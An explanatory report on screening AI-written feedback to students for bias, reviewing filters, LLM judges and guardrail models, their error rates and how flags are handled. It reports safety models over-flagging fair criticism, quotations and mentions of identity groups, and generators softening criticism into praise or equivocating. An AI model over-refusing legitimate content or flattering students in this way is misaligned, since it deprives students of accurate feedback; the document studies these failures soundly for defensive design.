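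The filter checked every message, from the student or the model, against a list of unambiguous curse words and then with OpenAI's moderation service, which scores messages from 0 to 1 for categories such as harassment and hate. The researchers included the list because teachers and parents can understand it more easily than a statistical model. To help set the score thresholds, 17 educators and system designers tried to provoke the tutor in 57 conversations. They reported 39 messages that the filter should have flagged.

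Rori then held 8,755 of these conversations with 8,168 students. No message from GPT-3.5 scored above 0.044, and the researchers found none of them objectionable. Students' messages scored as high as 0.989, but the filter flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000. These results are reassuring about abusive language but provide little evidence about bias, because the conversation followed a fixed plan and GPT-3.5 wasn't commenting on anyone's work. It therefore had few occasions to show low expectations.

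In an earlier classroom trial with 109 students, the model's highest-scoring message began "Oh, it seems like you might not understand the question". It scored only 0.010, although some teachers would find that opening slightly condescending.

Levonian and colleagues also looked at conversations in which a student's message came close to the threshold without crossing it. In 40 of them, the student had written something that called for caution or correction, and in three of those GPT-3.5 ignored the problem or equivocated. A filter that scores each message separately can't detect such replies or over-praise, because both are faulty only in relation to what the student wrote.

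A checker that also receives the student's work can in principle detect such problems. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested such a checker, which they originally called the Dean of LLM Tutors. It receives the assignment, the student's submission and the feedback, but not the student's identity, and labels the feedback on 16 points. Six concern content, such as specificity and motivational tone; seven record which kinds of feedback are present, such as advice on next steps or remarks about the student as a person; and three concern factual errors and contradictions. In the full design, the checker either approves the feedback or has the generator write it again.

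The experiment tested only the labels. Eight language models wrote feedback on 200 AI-written imitations of university computer science submissions, and three researchers labelled the feedback. Qian and colleagues then compared these labels with those of several OpenAI models. They prompted some of the models, with or without examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 pieces of labelled feedback. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The figures for the human coders are averages from a separate set of 16 pieces of feedback, so they are only roughly comparable with the models' figures.

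| Points labelled | Models with instructions only | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | Human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | −0.02 to 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Kinds of feedback | 0.46 to 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Factual errors and contradictions | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| All 16 together | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The separate rows are more informative than the bottom row, and they show that the fine-tuned model was well behind the human coders on content and on factual errors. The model looks as good as a person in the bottom row, but its overall kappa there is higher than its kappa for any of the three groups. This can happen when researchers pool questions that have different usual answers. Most feedback is clearly written and contains no factual errors, so a model that gives the usual answer to each question gets credit for agreement beyond chance.

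The models that had only instructions did especially badly on content, matching 59 to 66% of the human labels even though they received the whole submission. Another fine-tuned version matched 67.5% with a kappa of 0, apparently because it gave every piece of feedback the same mark. Newer models may do better, but including the essay in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a checker will make good use of it.

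None of the 16 points covers assumptions about a student's group. The closest point covers remarks about the student as a person, but it includes praise as well as insults. A developer who adopted this reviewer would need to add a question about bias and measure its accuracy separately.

Different checks can receive different material. In the ICLR system, the copy of Claude that removed wrong suggestions had the paper and could verify quotations against it. According to the published algorithm, the four final tests received only the finished list of reviewers' remarks and suggestions. A school could likewise give both the essay and the comment to a check on praise and assumptions, but only the comment to a check for slurs.

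The checker doesn't need information about the student's background to apply the rule, although that information might seem useful for deciding which stereotypes to look for. To assess a remark about Lucía's first language, the checker has to check whether she mentioned it in her essay, which it already has.

Background information could also make the checker's verdicts worse. Descriptions of students change the feedback that language models write, and may change how the models judge feedback. A checker told that Lucía has a learning disability might accept "Just filling a page is a real achievement for you!" as suitable encouragement. Sending her diagnosis to a second company would also create a privacy problem. Information about groups is useful for comparing many comments, but a developer can make that comparison separately from the check on each one.

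Essays contain cues of their own, such as names and pronouns. In *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) tested whether such cues affect a model that screens text for American schools. They replaced male pronouns with female ones in comments from news sites and, separately, typically White names with typically Black ones. The model's accuracy was 73.9% on the original comments, 74.1% after the pronoun swap and 74.3% after the name swap. This is a good sign, but accuracy can stay stable when individual verdicts change if the changes cancel out, so a developer should also count how many verdicts change.

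### Whether the generator should check its own work

Zhang and Luo used GPT-4o for all five agents, and Thakkar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 for all five steps that produced the feedback. Using one model is convenient because the school needs only one supplier and one privacy agreement. But the checker may miss biases that it shares with the generator. If a model tends to recommend short sentences to students with Spanish names, a second copy of it may well fail to flag that advice.

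How much a second checker improves recall depends on whether it misses the same violations as the first. Suppose a school uses two checkers, each with a recall of 0.70, and flags a comment if either one detects a violation. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the violations, so their combined recall is 0.91. If they always miss the same violations, recall stays at 0.70.

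Unrelated errors also mean that more acceptable comments are flagged. Both checkers would pass only 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of these comments, so the false positive rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.19. Real pairs probably fall between these extremes, even when the models come from different companies, because companies train on much of the same text.

Shared blind spots can also mislead a developer who tests only one checker. The checker may have a recall of 0.70 on biased comments from many sources but a lower recall on those written by another copy of the same model. The relevant figure is its recall on biased comments from the generator it will check.

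A checker may also approve feedback too readily. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this tendency in LLM judges "agreeableness bias". The paper includes a prompt for a model that checks AI-written feedback on high-school students' Python programs. Under this prompt, the model must find the mistakes in the student's code and compare them with the proposed correction before it evaluates the feedback.

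The same order could help with essays. The checker would list the main weaknesses of Lucía's paragraph before assessing the comment. With the missing evidence already on that list, it could report that a cheerful comment dealing only with an apostrophe leaves out the main problem.

There is little direct evidence on whether models favour their own feedback. Qian and colleagues used their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to score feedback from ten models, including the ordinary GPT-4.1. For content, it gave 99.4 out of 100 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.2 to o3 and 99.1 to GPT-4.1. These scores show no obvious favouritism, but they are so close to the maximum that any favouritism would be hard to detect.

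People who label test comments need to be independent of the checker too. When the coders in that study looked for factual errors, they could consult labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro. Of the models that had only instructions, o3-pro agreed best with the coders on those errors. It may have been the best at finding them, but the coders may also have adopted some of its labels. A school that measures a checker's accuracy should have people label the comments before they see the checker's output.

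A different model is the better choice for the checker if the budget and privacy rules allow it. Otherwise, the developer can at least give a second copy of the same model separate instructions and withhold the generator's reasons for its comment, because a persuasive explanation of why Lucía needs short sentences could make biased advice look justified.

### How long the check can take

Zhang and Luo's system takes about 8 seconds to score a reflection and 33 seconds to produce the complete feedback. The other 25 seconds cover the Equity Monitor, the questions for the learner, the final comment and the last check. Zhang and Luo don't report a separate time for the Equity Monitor. If 30 students submitted reflections together and the system handled them one at a time, the last student would wait almost 17 minutes. Handling ten at a time would cut the wait to under two minutes.

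The researchers estimated a cost of about 0.16 cents per reflection. They used GPT-4o mini prices but describe the agents as GPT-4o, so the estimate is a poor basis for a budget. The ICLR system cost about 50 cents per review and took roughly a minute. Four of its five steps took an entire research paper as input, so a school essay should cost much less.

A delay of a minute hardly matters for homework feedback. The ICLR system waited an hour so that reviewers could first correct small mistakes in their reviews. Conversations with an AI tutor are harder to check because chatbots usually display a reply while generating it, so the student may read part of a comment before the checker has seen all of it. The system has to either hold the text back until the check is finished or risk showing the student a sentence that it later removes.

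Making a checker faster can make it less accurate. The screening model of Niknazar and colleagues, an early system from 2024, had to check everything users entered and everything the platform generated. The researchers wanted a typical response time of one second for shorter texts and three seconds for longer ones. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model, to recognise unsuitable material, which included pornography and racist ideologies but also controversial topics such as divorce. The model had a recall of 80.8% and a false positive rate of 7.6% with a long prompt and a full answer. A shorter prompt and a coded answer made it faster but lowered recall to 74.2%. The false positive rate also fell, to 6.4%.

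Choosing the faster version may have been reasonable for a platform designed to handle up to tens of thousands of checks per second, but a school that returns essays the next day has no reason to give up the slower version's extra catches. General safety models still vary widely on educational material. In one set of tests, *Poly-Guard* (2025) found an average F1 of 0.32 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.60 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail.

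### When the checker gives no answer

A checker can time out, lose its connection or return output that the rest of the system can't interpret. The developer needs to decide in advance what happens to a comment left without a verdict. A system that *fails open* releases the comment, while one that *fails closed* withholds it.

Suppose the checker gives no answer for 10 comments in 1,000, and 2% of all comments break the rule. If these failures are random, failing open would release one unchecked violation in every 5,000 comments on average. Failing closed would withhold 49 acceptable comments to stop that one. Failing open looks attractive at that ratio, but the ratio depends on the failures being random, and they may not be. A comment on an essay about racism, for example, may be more likely than others to make a model refuse or ramble. During a complete outage, failing open would also release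 every comment unchecked.

Feedback on homework is rarely so urgent that a school has to choose between these two options. The system can try again and then pass the comment to a teacher. Niknazar and colleagues planned a retry in which the software could switch to a longer prompt and a longer answer if it couldn't interpret the model's short coded answer. They expected this to keep errors to no more than one in 10,000 requests, though it would delay the affected texts.

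How missing answers are counted can also distort a comparison between checkers. When Niknazar and colleagues tested other companies' models, they tried up to five times to get a clear verdict and, if they still had none, counted the text as inappropriate. This raises a model's recall when the text really is inappropriate and adds a false positive when it isn't. On the comments from news sites, Gemini Pro had a recall of 79% and a precision of 43%, but the results don't show how many of its flags were really missing answers. Anyone comparing checkers should ask for the number of missing answers separately.

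Some failures produce no error message. Suppose the checker returns either APPROPRIATE or INAPPROPRIATE, and the code releases a comment if the output contains APPROPRIATE. Since INAPPROPRIATE also contains that string, the system will release every comment the checker flags. Its records will show no blocked comments, which a school could mistake for a sign that the generator is working well. Developers can catch this error by regularly testing the system with a comment it should block, such as "Only someone who can't be bothered would hand this in."

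The message that replaces a blocked comment also needs care. In Rori, if a student's message triggers the filter, the tutor either asks the student to try again or, for serious matters such as self-harm, ends the conversation and alerts staff. Levonian and colleagues describe the same two actions for messages that GPT-3.5 generates. If GPT-3.5 had written something offensive, the student might have been asked to rephrase, as though the student were at fault. This never happened in the trial because the filter flagged none of the model's messages.

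Sending nothing can be just as confusing. An ICLR reviewer who received no feedback might have written a good review, been in the control group, or been one of the 829 whose feedback failed the tests. Lucía could easily take silence as a judgement on her essay, especially if her classmates already have their comments. A short notice would prevent that: "Your feedback isn't ready yet. This has nothing to do with your essay, and your teacher will send it to you."

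## Why filters flag legitimate criticism

Even a fairly good checker can be wrong about most of the comments it flags. Biased comments are probably rare, so a checker that catches a large share of them and wrongly flags only a small share of acceptable comments can easily flag more acceptable comments than biased ones.

Suppose a feedback system writes 10,000 comments, of which 100 are biased and 9,900 are acceptable. A filter with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 80 of the biased comments and 495 of the acceptable ones. Its precision is 80 ÷ 575, or about 14%, so about six in seven flags are mistaken. A teacher with 30 students who each get five comments would see eight or nine flags per assignment, of which about one would be correct.

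For a base rate b, a recall r and a false positive rate f, the general formula is

precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table keeps recall at 80% and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Biased comments flagged | Acceptable comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 45% |
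| 0.1% | 5% | 8 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8 of 10 | about 100 of 9,990 | 7% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. With the numbers in the top row, a checker that caught all 100 biased comments would have a precision of only 17%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% at a base rate of 1%, and to about 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%.

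The base rate of biased or exclusionary language in AI-written feedback is unknown. A rough comparison comes from GitHub, a website where programmers discuss and correct each other's code. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) labelled 946 of 124,757 conversations, or 0.76%, as toxic. Researchers use "toxic" for rude, disrespectful or hostile language, which only partly overlaps with demeaning wording. People wrote those conversations, so a language model trained to be polite may well have a lower rate.

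The recall and false positive rate in the example are realistic for a recent model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on 766 Reddit posts about AI. The model caught 88 of the 112 toxic posts, or 79%, and flagged 32 of the 654 acceptable ones, or 4.9%. Its precision reached 73% because toxic posts were common in that sample.

Splitting the sample by type of community shows the effect of the base rate. In communities devoted to fighting over AI, more than a quarter of the posts were toxic, and 83 of 108 flags were correct. In general AI communities, only 7 of 384 posts were toxic, and 5 of 12 flags were correct. The false positive rate was also lower in the general communities, at 2% compared with 9%. Had it stayed at 9%, only about 13% of the flags there would have been correct. A school therefore can't assume that a false positive rate measured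 on one kind of text will hold for its own.

### What peer reviews show about criticism and abuse

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a checker flags acceptable comments in the first place. The most relevant evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. Like feedback to students, a peer review is supposed to find faults, and some reviewers are rude about it. Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They count a sentence as toxic if it fits any of four categories:

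- Emotive comments use sarcasm, loaded words or rhetorical questions, such as "Did the authors even read the submission guidelines?"
- Unconstructive feedback gives no reasons or suggestions, as in "The analysis is shallow."
- Personal attacks concern the authors instead of the paper, as in "They should find a different career."
- Excessive negativity dwells on flaws and admits no merit, as in "This paper has no significance."

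The sentences came from public reviews for computer science conferences and workshops. Five students picked out sentences that might be toxic. Senior researchers judged them, discussed their disagreements and dropped any sentence they couldn't agree on. This left 131 toxic and 182 acceptable sentences. Leaving out the disputed sentences makes the test easier than real reviews would be.

Google's Perspective API was no use on these sentences. Its toxicity scores averaged 0.03 out of 1, with a maximum of 0.32, so it would have flagged nothing at a common threshold of 0.4. GPT-4 flagged too many sentences when the prompt only asked whether a sentence was toxic. The table shows how GPT-4's answers changed with the instructions, using counts calculated from the averages that Luo and colleagues published.

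| Instructions to GPT-4 | Toxic sentences flagged (of 131) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 182) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple question | 128 | 165 | 0.06 |
| A one-paragraph summary of the definition | 118 | 94 | 0.35 |
| Detailed definitions of all four categories | 101 | 38 | 0.56 |

With the simple question, GPT-4 flagged nearly every sentence. The detailed definitions removed more than three-quarters of its false positives, but it then missed 30 toxic sentences instead of 3. GPT-3.5 improved too, though only to a kappa of 0.28. The smaller open models did badly with the simple question and gave no usable answers to the detailed one. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates are out of date. A current model may still treat criticism as toxic when the prompt doesn't define the term, so this is worth checking.

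Not all of this applies to student feedback. The largest category was unconstructive feedback, which a bias filter should not flag. "The analysis is shallow" is poor feedback, but it doesn't belittle anyone or assume anything about a group. A checker that used these definitions would flag many vague but harmless comments. The benchmark also contains only five personal attacks, the category closest to demeaning wording, and none of its categories covers assumptions about a group. The models also judged single sentences. "Your second paragraph is weak" looks unconstructive alone, but the next sentence may explain why, so a checker for student feedback should evaluate the whole comment.

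The annotators disagreed about words such as "just" and "any", and the test they settled on could be useful to schools. If removing an emphatic word weakens the criticism, the sentence is assertive and acceptable. Removing "any" from "You don't give any evidence" would weaken the point that Lucía has none at all, whereas "even be bothered to" in "You couldn't even be bothered to give evidence" adds only contempt.

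Luo and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite toxic sentences in a friendlier way while keeping the criticism. They gave it all five personal attacks and ten sentences from each of the other categories. It changed "I find this assumption absurd" to "I respectfully disagree with this assumption", for example. Human judges preferred the new version in 28 of 35 cases.

GPT-3.5 turned one criticism into praise, a failure that would matter a great deal in a classroom. The reviewer had called a paper's novelty "incremental", meaning that the paper added little. GPT-3.5 kept the word but called it "a positive aspect of the study". The judges rejected that version, but they accepted several that were more polite without being more helpful, such as one that changed "Major baselines are missing" into a suggestion to include them. The test measured which wording people liked, so it can't show whether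 an author would learn as much from the new sentence.

### Negative words and the word "you"

Criticism contains negative words. For example, an invented comment on Lucía's essay reads: "Your weakest paragraph is the second. The claim about concentration fails because nothing supports it." The comment is fair, but a checker that reacts to "weakest", "fails" and "nothing" will flag it.

Rizvi and colleagues found this kind of reaction in their collection of Reddit sentences about autism. They examined sentences on which the human annotators agreed with one another but the language models disagreed with them. Llama 3 had labelled 42 of these sentences as ableist, although no annotator had. Of the 42, 34 contained negative words such as "burden", "harm" or "stupid", and another two contained slurs, none of them directed against autistic people. One misjudged sentence reported an organisation's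 view that being autistic is horrible, a view the writer explicitly rejected. The other models agreed with most of Llama's mistaken labels, so adding a second model would not have removed them. The researchers chose sentences the models had got wrong, so these counts describe typical errors and not how often they occur.

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four small models explain how they classified sentences from the same collection. The explanations often relied on single words, whereas the human annotators considered who was speaking and why. Relying on single words also produced false negatives. The models usually passed sentences that described autism as a deficit or an illness, even after seeing 58 examples that people had labelled as prejudiced. A feedback checker that worked this way would flag the word "fails" but pass a patronising comment such as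 "Just filling a page is a real achievement for you!"

Larger collections show the same pattern. Out of 4,000 comments from news sites, a classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged 196 correctly and 118 by mistake. The comments flagged by mistake were political or emotional but did not harass anyone.

Feedback can also cause false positives because it addresses the student directly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million human-labelled comments from news sites. Among the comments the raters considered acceptable, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", but 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study reacted too strongly to "you".

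Comments with more of these words might be flagged because they are longer or angrier, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". When Yue and Vance made this change throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments, the share of acceptable comments that Haiku flagged fell from 18.8% to 15.8%. The pronoun itself therefore causes some of the flags, but not most.

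An ordinary piece of feedback can easily use "you" four times: "You say pupils would concentrate better, but you cite no study. You also forget the parents you mention at the start." The effect may be weaker for AI feedback, though, because Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, which resemble AI feedback more than arguments under a news story do. A developer can test this by rewriting a few hundred acceptable comments in the third person and counting how many of the filter's verdicts change.

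### Quoting a word without endorsing it

Teachers often quote students' words back to them, and some of those words are offensive. Suppose Lucía quotes a councillor's insult about teenagers. The generator might respond, "You quote the councillor who called teenagers 'lazy and useless'. Now show that he is wrong, with a figure on how much they sleep." The insult is the councillor's, and the comment asks Lucía to argue against it.

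Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models make this distinction in replies written to oppose hate speech. People writing such replies often repeat the words they reject. GPT-4, now long out of date, flagged 8.9% of the replies as hateful, and Google's Perspective API flagged about 20%.

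Quotation marks made false flags more common. In a parallel test on replies correcting false claims, GPT-4 misclassified 25% of the replies with quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to quote exactly when the language is most severe. Developers therefore can't rely on quotation marks to keep a checker from flagging a harmless word.

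The models in *Beyond Keywords* similarly labelled sentences with slurs as ableist almost every time, even when the writer was quoting someone to disagree. They also often attributed quoted views to the writer.

A rule can explicitly exempt quotation. The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), for example, exempts academic discussion, quotation for analysis and genuine questions about sensitive topics. A school could use a similar exemption, as long as it doesn't excuse comments that quote a student to mock the student.

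### Mentions of identity

Some checkers seem to react to the mere mention of a group. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three safety models, or guardrails, and four filters that developers use to clean training data. The test sentences came from a large public copy of the web.

Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 30% of those mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. The other two guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, showed gaps in the same direction. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of those the guardrails flagged.

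These numbers probably overstate the problem for a school. The 500 sentences deliberately included many on which the systems disagreed, and the two students didn't always agree. The identity figures also don't separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of the sentence's topic. Several of the published examples advertise sexual services, and if web pages mention women in such advertisements more often than men, a guardrail would flag more sentences about women even if the word "woman" had no effect.

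Gligorić and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because all their texts opposed hatred. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 9% of those that defended people of colour, but about 1% of those that defended women and none that defended disabled people. The replies also differed in ways other than which group they defended.

A filter could make the same error with this comment on a history essay: "Your paragraph on Jewish refugees is the clearest. Add the date of the law you mention." The comment contains no insult and no assumption about the student, and it mentions Jewish refugees because the student wrote about them.

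### Essays about racism or disability

All these causes can occur together when a student writes about prejudice. The essay contains painful words, quotes people who used them, and names the groups they were aimed at. Good feedback has to do the same. If a classmate of Lucía's writes about racism in football, a useful comment might be: "You say the chant was racist but never explain what made it racist. Quote the line about monkeys and explain its history." A vaguer comment without those words would be less likely to trigger a flag, but the student would not know what to add.

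Feedback on essays about the writer's own life is especially at risk of being wrongly flagged. Of the 42 sentences that Llama 3 wrongly labelled as ableist, 29 came from discussions among autistic people. In *Beyond Keywords*, the models flagged "aspie", an older and now controversial short form of Asperger's, even when the writers used it for themselves. If a student calls herself an aspie and the feedback repeats her word, a checker that works this way will flag the comment, even though it respects her choice.

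Even a moderate difference in false positive rates would be noticeable. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5% of comments on most essays and 20% of comments on essays about racism. If each student gets five comments and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken flag is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) for most students and 67% (1 − 0.80⁵) for those writing about racism. If the system deletes flagged comments, students writing about racism lose more of their feedback. Minority students may choose such subjects more often than others, and the filter would then create bias across comments, which it cannot detect.

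For these essays, a developer can give the checker the essay, state in the rule that the essay may contain offensive words, and measure the false positive rate separately. Exempting the essays from the filter would be risky, because a generator may be more likely to write something stereotyped when the essay leads it to discuss a group.

### Strong criticism and hostility

A filter can also flag a forceful comment when no single word in it explains the flag: "This is not yet an argument. You state your opinion three times and defend it nowhere." Lucía may not enjoy reading that, but it is accurate and concerns only her essay.

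Zhang, Jiang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to treat strong criticism as acceptable unless it became rude or insulting. Of the 32 acceptable posts that it flagged anyway, 22 were criticism or disagreement. Thirteen of these criticised AI products or companies with swearing or strong words, and nine disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone. Of the other ten, three reported harassment and seven were jokes, satire, quotations or people's remarks about themselves. AI feedback rarely contains swearing, which should remove some of these errors, but the nine disagreements without insults are closer to what an AI writes.

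Rahman and colleagues tested ToxiShield, a detector that other researchers had built for discussions about software, on GitHub conversations. It often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording regardless of the rest of the conversation. On 5,000 conversations that people had checked, it made roughly 70 correct flags and 650 mistaken ones, judging by the published scores. Even with specialised training, a detector can evidently mistake a complaint about code for an attack on the programmer.

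Other models on the same site erred in the opposite direction. Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, passed all 696 acceptable conversations in a test set but missed half of the 202 toxic ones. A smaller model, Ministral, labelled the full collection, and people then reviewed 1,874 conversations it seemed likely to have mislabelled. They changed 155 labels from acceptable to toxic and only 14 from toxic to acceptable. Under Ministral's instructions, harsh technical criticism could be acceptable if it remained professional.

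Over-flagging is therefore common but not inevitable. A developer who has read only about false positives might loosen a checker that already misses half of the violations, so developers should measure both kinds of error before changing it.

### Whether to tolerate the false positives

There is a reasonable case for accepting many mistaken flags, because a demeaning comment can hurt a student as soon as she reads it, while a mistaken flag may take a teacher half a minute to check. Two reviewers working for Rahman and colleagues took about 16 hours to review 1,874 conversations, or 31 seconds each. At that pace, a teacher would need about five hours to check the 575 flags in the opening example and 85 hours to check all 10,000 comments. Although only 14% of the flags are correct, the teacher would find 80 of the 100 biased comments with about 6% of the work.

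Mistaken flags fall disproportionately on criticism. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of 9,900 acceptable comments, or 495, and 2,000 of the acceptable comments contain direct criticism. If the mistaken flags divide as they did in the debates about AI, where 22 in 32 fell on criticism or disagreement, about 340 would fall on the critical comments. The filter would then wrongly flag 17% of the critical comments and 2% of the other acceptable ones.

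Students with the weakest drafts presumably get the most criticism, so mistaken flags would affect them most. If the filter removes or softens what it flags, these students lose advice they need, and nobody may notice because the remaining comments are pleasant. A teacher who has just dismissed six mistaken flags may approve the seventh flagged comment without reading it properly.

Real violations can also cluster among critical comments. In the peer reviews that Luo and colleagues studied, toxic sentences came disproportionately from reviewers who wanted to reject the paper. Exempting critical comments would remove the check where it may be most needed. On balance, many false positives are tolerable if a person reviews each flag and can release the comment unchanged, but they are much harder to justify if software deletes or rewrites comments without review.

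### Remedies that researchers have measured

Several changes reduce false positives, but most also reduce the share of violations the checker catches. None of the measurements in the table comes from feedback to students.

| Change | Kind of text | Acceptable texts flagged | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed definitions instead of a simple question (GPT-4) | Peer reviews | 91% → 21% | 98% → 77% |
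| Explaining use and mention, with examples and step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) | Replies to hate speech | 8.9% → 1.6% | 80% → 78% |
| Putting "you" into the third person (Claude Haiku 5.5) | News comments | 18.8% → 15.8% | 65.0% → 60.7% |
| Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.4 mini | Posts about AI | about 17% → 4.9% | 98% → 79% |

The most effective fix was explaining the difference between using a word and mentioning it, which removed more than four-fifths of the mistaken flags and lowered recall by only two percentage points. This explanation is also easy to add to an LLM judge's prompt. Rewriting pronouns helped much less, and is more useful for diagnosing a checker than for fixing one.

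Giving a model extra context or examples does not reliably make it more accurate. Yue and Vance found that Haiku wrongly rated replies deep in a discussion as more toxic, largely because they contain the word "you" more often. Showing it the comment being answered made this error slightly worse. In *Beyond Keywords*, giving the models labelled examples or telling them to answer from an autistic person's point of view did little to bring their judgments closer to those of autistic people. Rizvi and colleagues trained a small model on their Reddit sentences, but considered its false positive rate too high for moderation.

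Another option is to keep the checker's verdicts and have a person review the doubtful ones. A model's own confidence is an unreliable way to identify them. In the peer-review test, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 0.56 to 0.63 when Luo and colleagues counted only the answers it gave with more than 95% confidence. On GitHub, Ministral was often confident when it was wrong, and the best confidence threshold found only 14% of its errors. Reviewing the cases where a second model disagreed found 5%.

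Rahman and colleagues had more success with a validator, a small program that predicts when Ministral's verdict is wrong. Ministral also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on eight features, including hostility towards a person, hostility towards the code, subtle criticism and signs of agreement. The researchers trained the validator on 898 human-labelled conversations to recognise the combinations of scores that tended to accompany errors. In cross-validation, which tests a program on examples held back from its training, the validator selected 80 conversations for review, including 54 of Ministral's 78 errors (69%).

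A feedback system could adopt the same design. The checker would score each comment for harshness towards the work, remarks about the student, quotation and mentions of a group, and the validator would learn which combinations lead to mistakes. The validator would need several hundred comments with human labels, including enough errors to learn from. It might also work less well than on GitHub, because the most informative feature there was whether a conversation grew more heated over time, which a single comment on an essay can't show.

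## Acting on a flag without losing the criticism

A mistaken flag does harm only when the system acts on it. The system can drop the comment, have the generator write a new one, reword the flagged part, or send the comment to a teacher. Some of these responses preserve fair criticism much better than others, so the same checker can do serious damage in one feedback system and hardly any in another.

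### Four responses to a flag

Suppose the checker flags two comments on Lucía's essay:

> Your second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim. As English is not your first language, keep your sentences short.

> This paragraph fails. You claim that pupils would concentrate better and offer no evidence whatsoever.

The first flag is correct because the comment is based on an assumption about her English. The second is a false positive because that comment, though harsh, is only about the work.

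If the system drops both comments, Lucía never learns that her paragraph lacks evidence. The filter in the earlier example raised 80 correct flags and 495 mistaken ones, so dropping every comment it flagged would remove about six acceptable comments for each biased one.

Regenerating gives Lucía something to read, but the new comment may be about a different weakness. Suppose half of the generator's drafts directly criticise the missing evidence and the other half say something milder. Suppose also that the checker flags 17% of the critical drafts and 2% of the mild ones, as in the estimate for critical comments above. If the system regenerates until a draft passes, the share of released comments that mention the missing evidence is

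(0.5 × 0.83) ÷ (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.46

That is a small drop from one half. A stricter checker that flags half of the critical drafts lowers the share to 0.34. A teacher is unlikely to notice, because each released comment looks complete and reasonable.

Regenerating can also bring the bias back. If the prompt describes Lucía as an English learner, the next draft may well recommend short sentences again. Before asking for a new draft, the developer should remove descriptions of the student from the prompt and add a list of the first draft's criticisms so that the new one covers them.

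Rewriting keeps most of the original text, which makes it the best automatic response to a correct flag. A comment flagged by mistake contains no offending phrase, but a model told to repair it may change it anyway. "Offer no evidence whatsoever" could become "might benefit from more evidence", which wrongly implies that Lucía has some. One safeguard is to have the model either quote the words that break the rule or answer that there are none. If it quotes nothing, the system can send the comment to a teacher, or release it unchanged if no teacher is available.

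A teacher can recognise a false positive and release the comment unchanged. This takes perhaps half a minute per flag, and a student who uses a chatbot alone has no teacher to do it. If the teacher's screen shows a softened version beside the original, a busy teacher may choose the softer one because it seems safer, so releasing the original should take no more effort than accepting the change.

| Response | Effect on a biased comment | Effect on a fair comment flagged by mistake |
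|---|---|---|
| Drop | Removes the bias and any useful criticism with it | The criticism disappears |
| Regenerate | May remove the bias, or repeat it if the cause is in the prompt | A milder comment on another point may replace it |
| Rewrite | Removes the offending phrase and can keep the rest | May weaken the criticism |
| Send to a teacher | The teacher can edit it | The teacher can release it unchanged, after a delay |

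### Changing one phrase and checking the rest

A careful rewrite starts with a list of everything the student could use. Here is an invented comment on Lucía's essay:

> Your second paragraph claims that pupils would concentrate better, but it gives no evidence. Add a study or an example from your own school. You mention parents who leave for work at seven, but you never answer them. Write two sentences in reply. Because English is not your first language, your last sentence runs on for 52 words. Split it after "tired".

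The comment lists three faults and gives a next step for each. Only the words "Because English is not your first language" break the rule. Deleting them leaves "Your last sentence runs on for 52 words. Split it after 'tired'." The rest of the comment stays the same.

A model with looser instructions, for instance to make the comment inclusive and supportive, might produce this instead:

> You make a thoughtful point about concentration, and a study could make it even more convincing! It's great that you considered parents too. To help your ideas shine, try splitting your last sentence after "tired".

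| Item in the original | After deleting the phrase | In the kinder version |
|---|---|---|
| The second paragraph gives no evidence | Kept | Lost |
| Add a study or a school example | Kept | Weakened to an optional extra |
| The essay never answers the parents | Kept | Turned into praise |
| Write two sentences in reply | Kept | Lost |
| The last sentence runs on for 52 words | Kept | Lost |
| Split it after "tired" | Kept | Kept |

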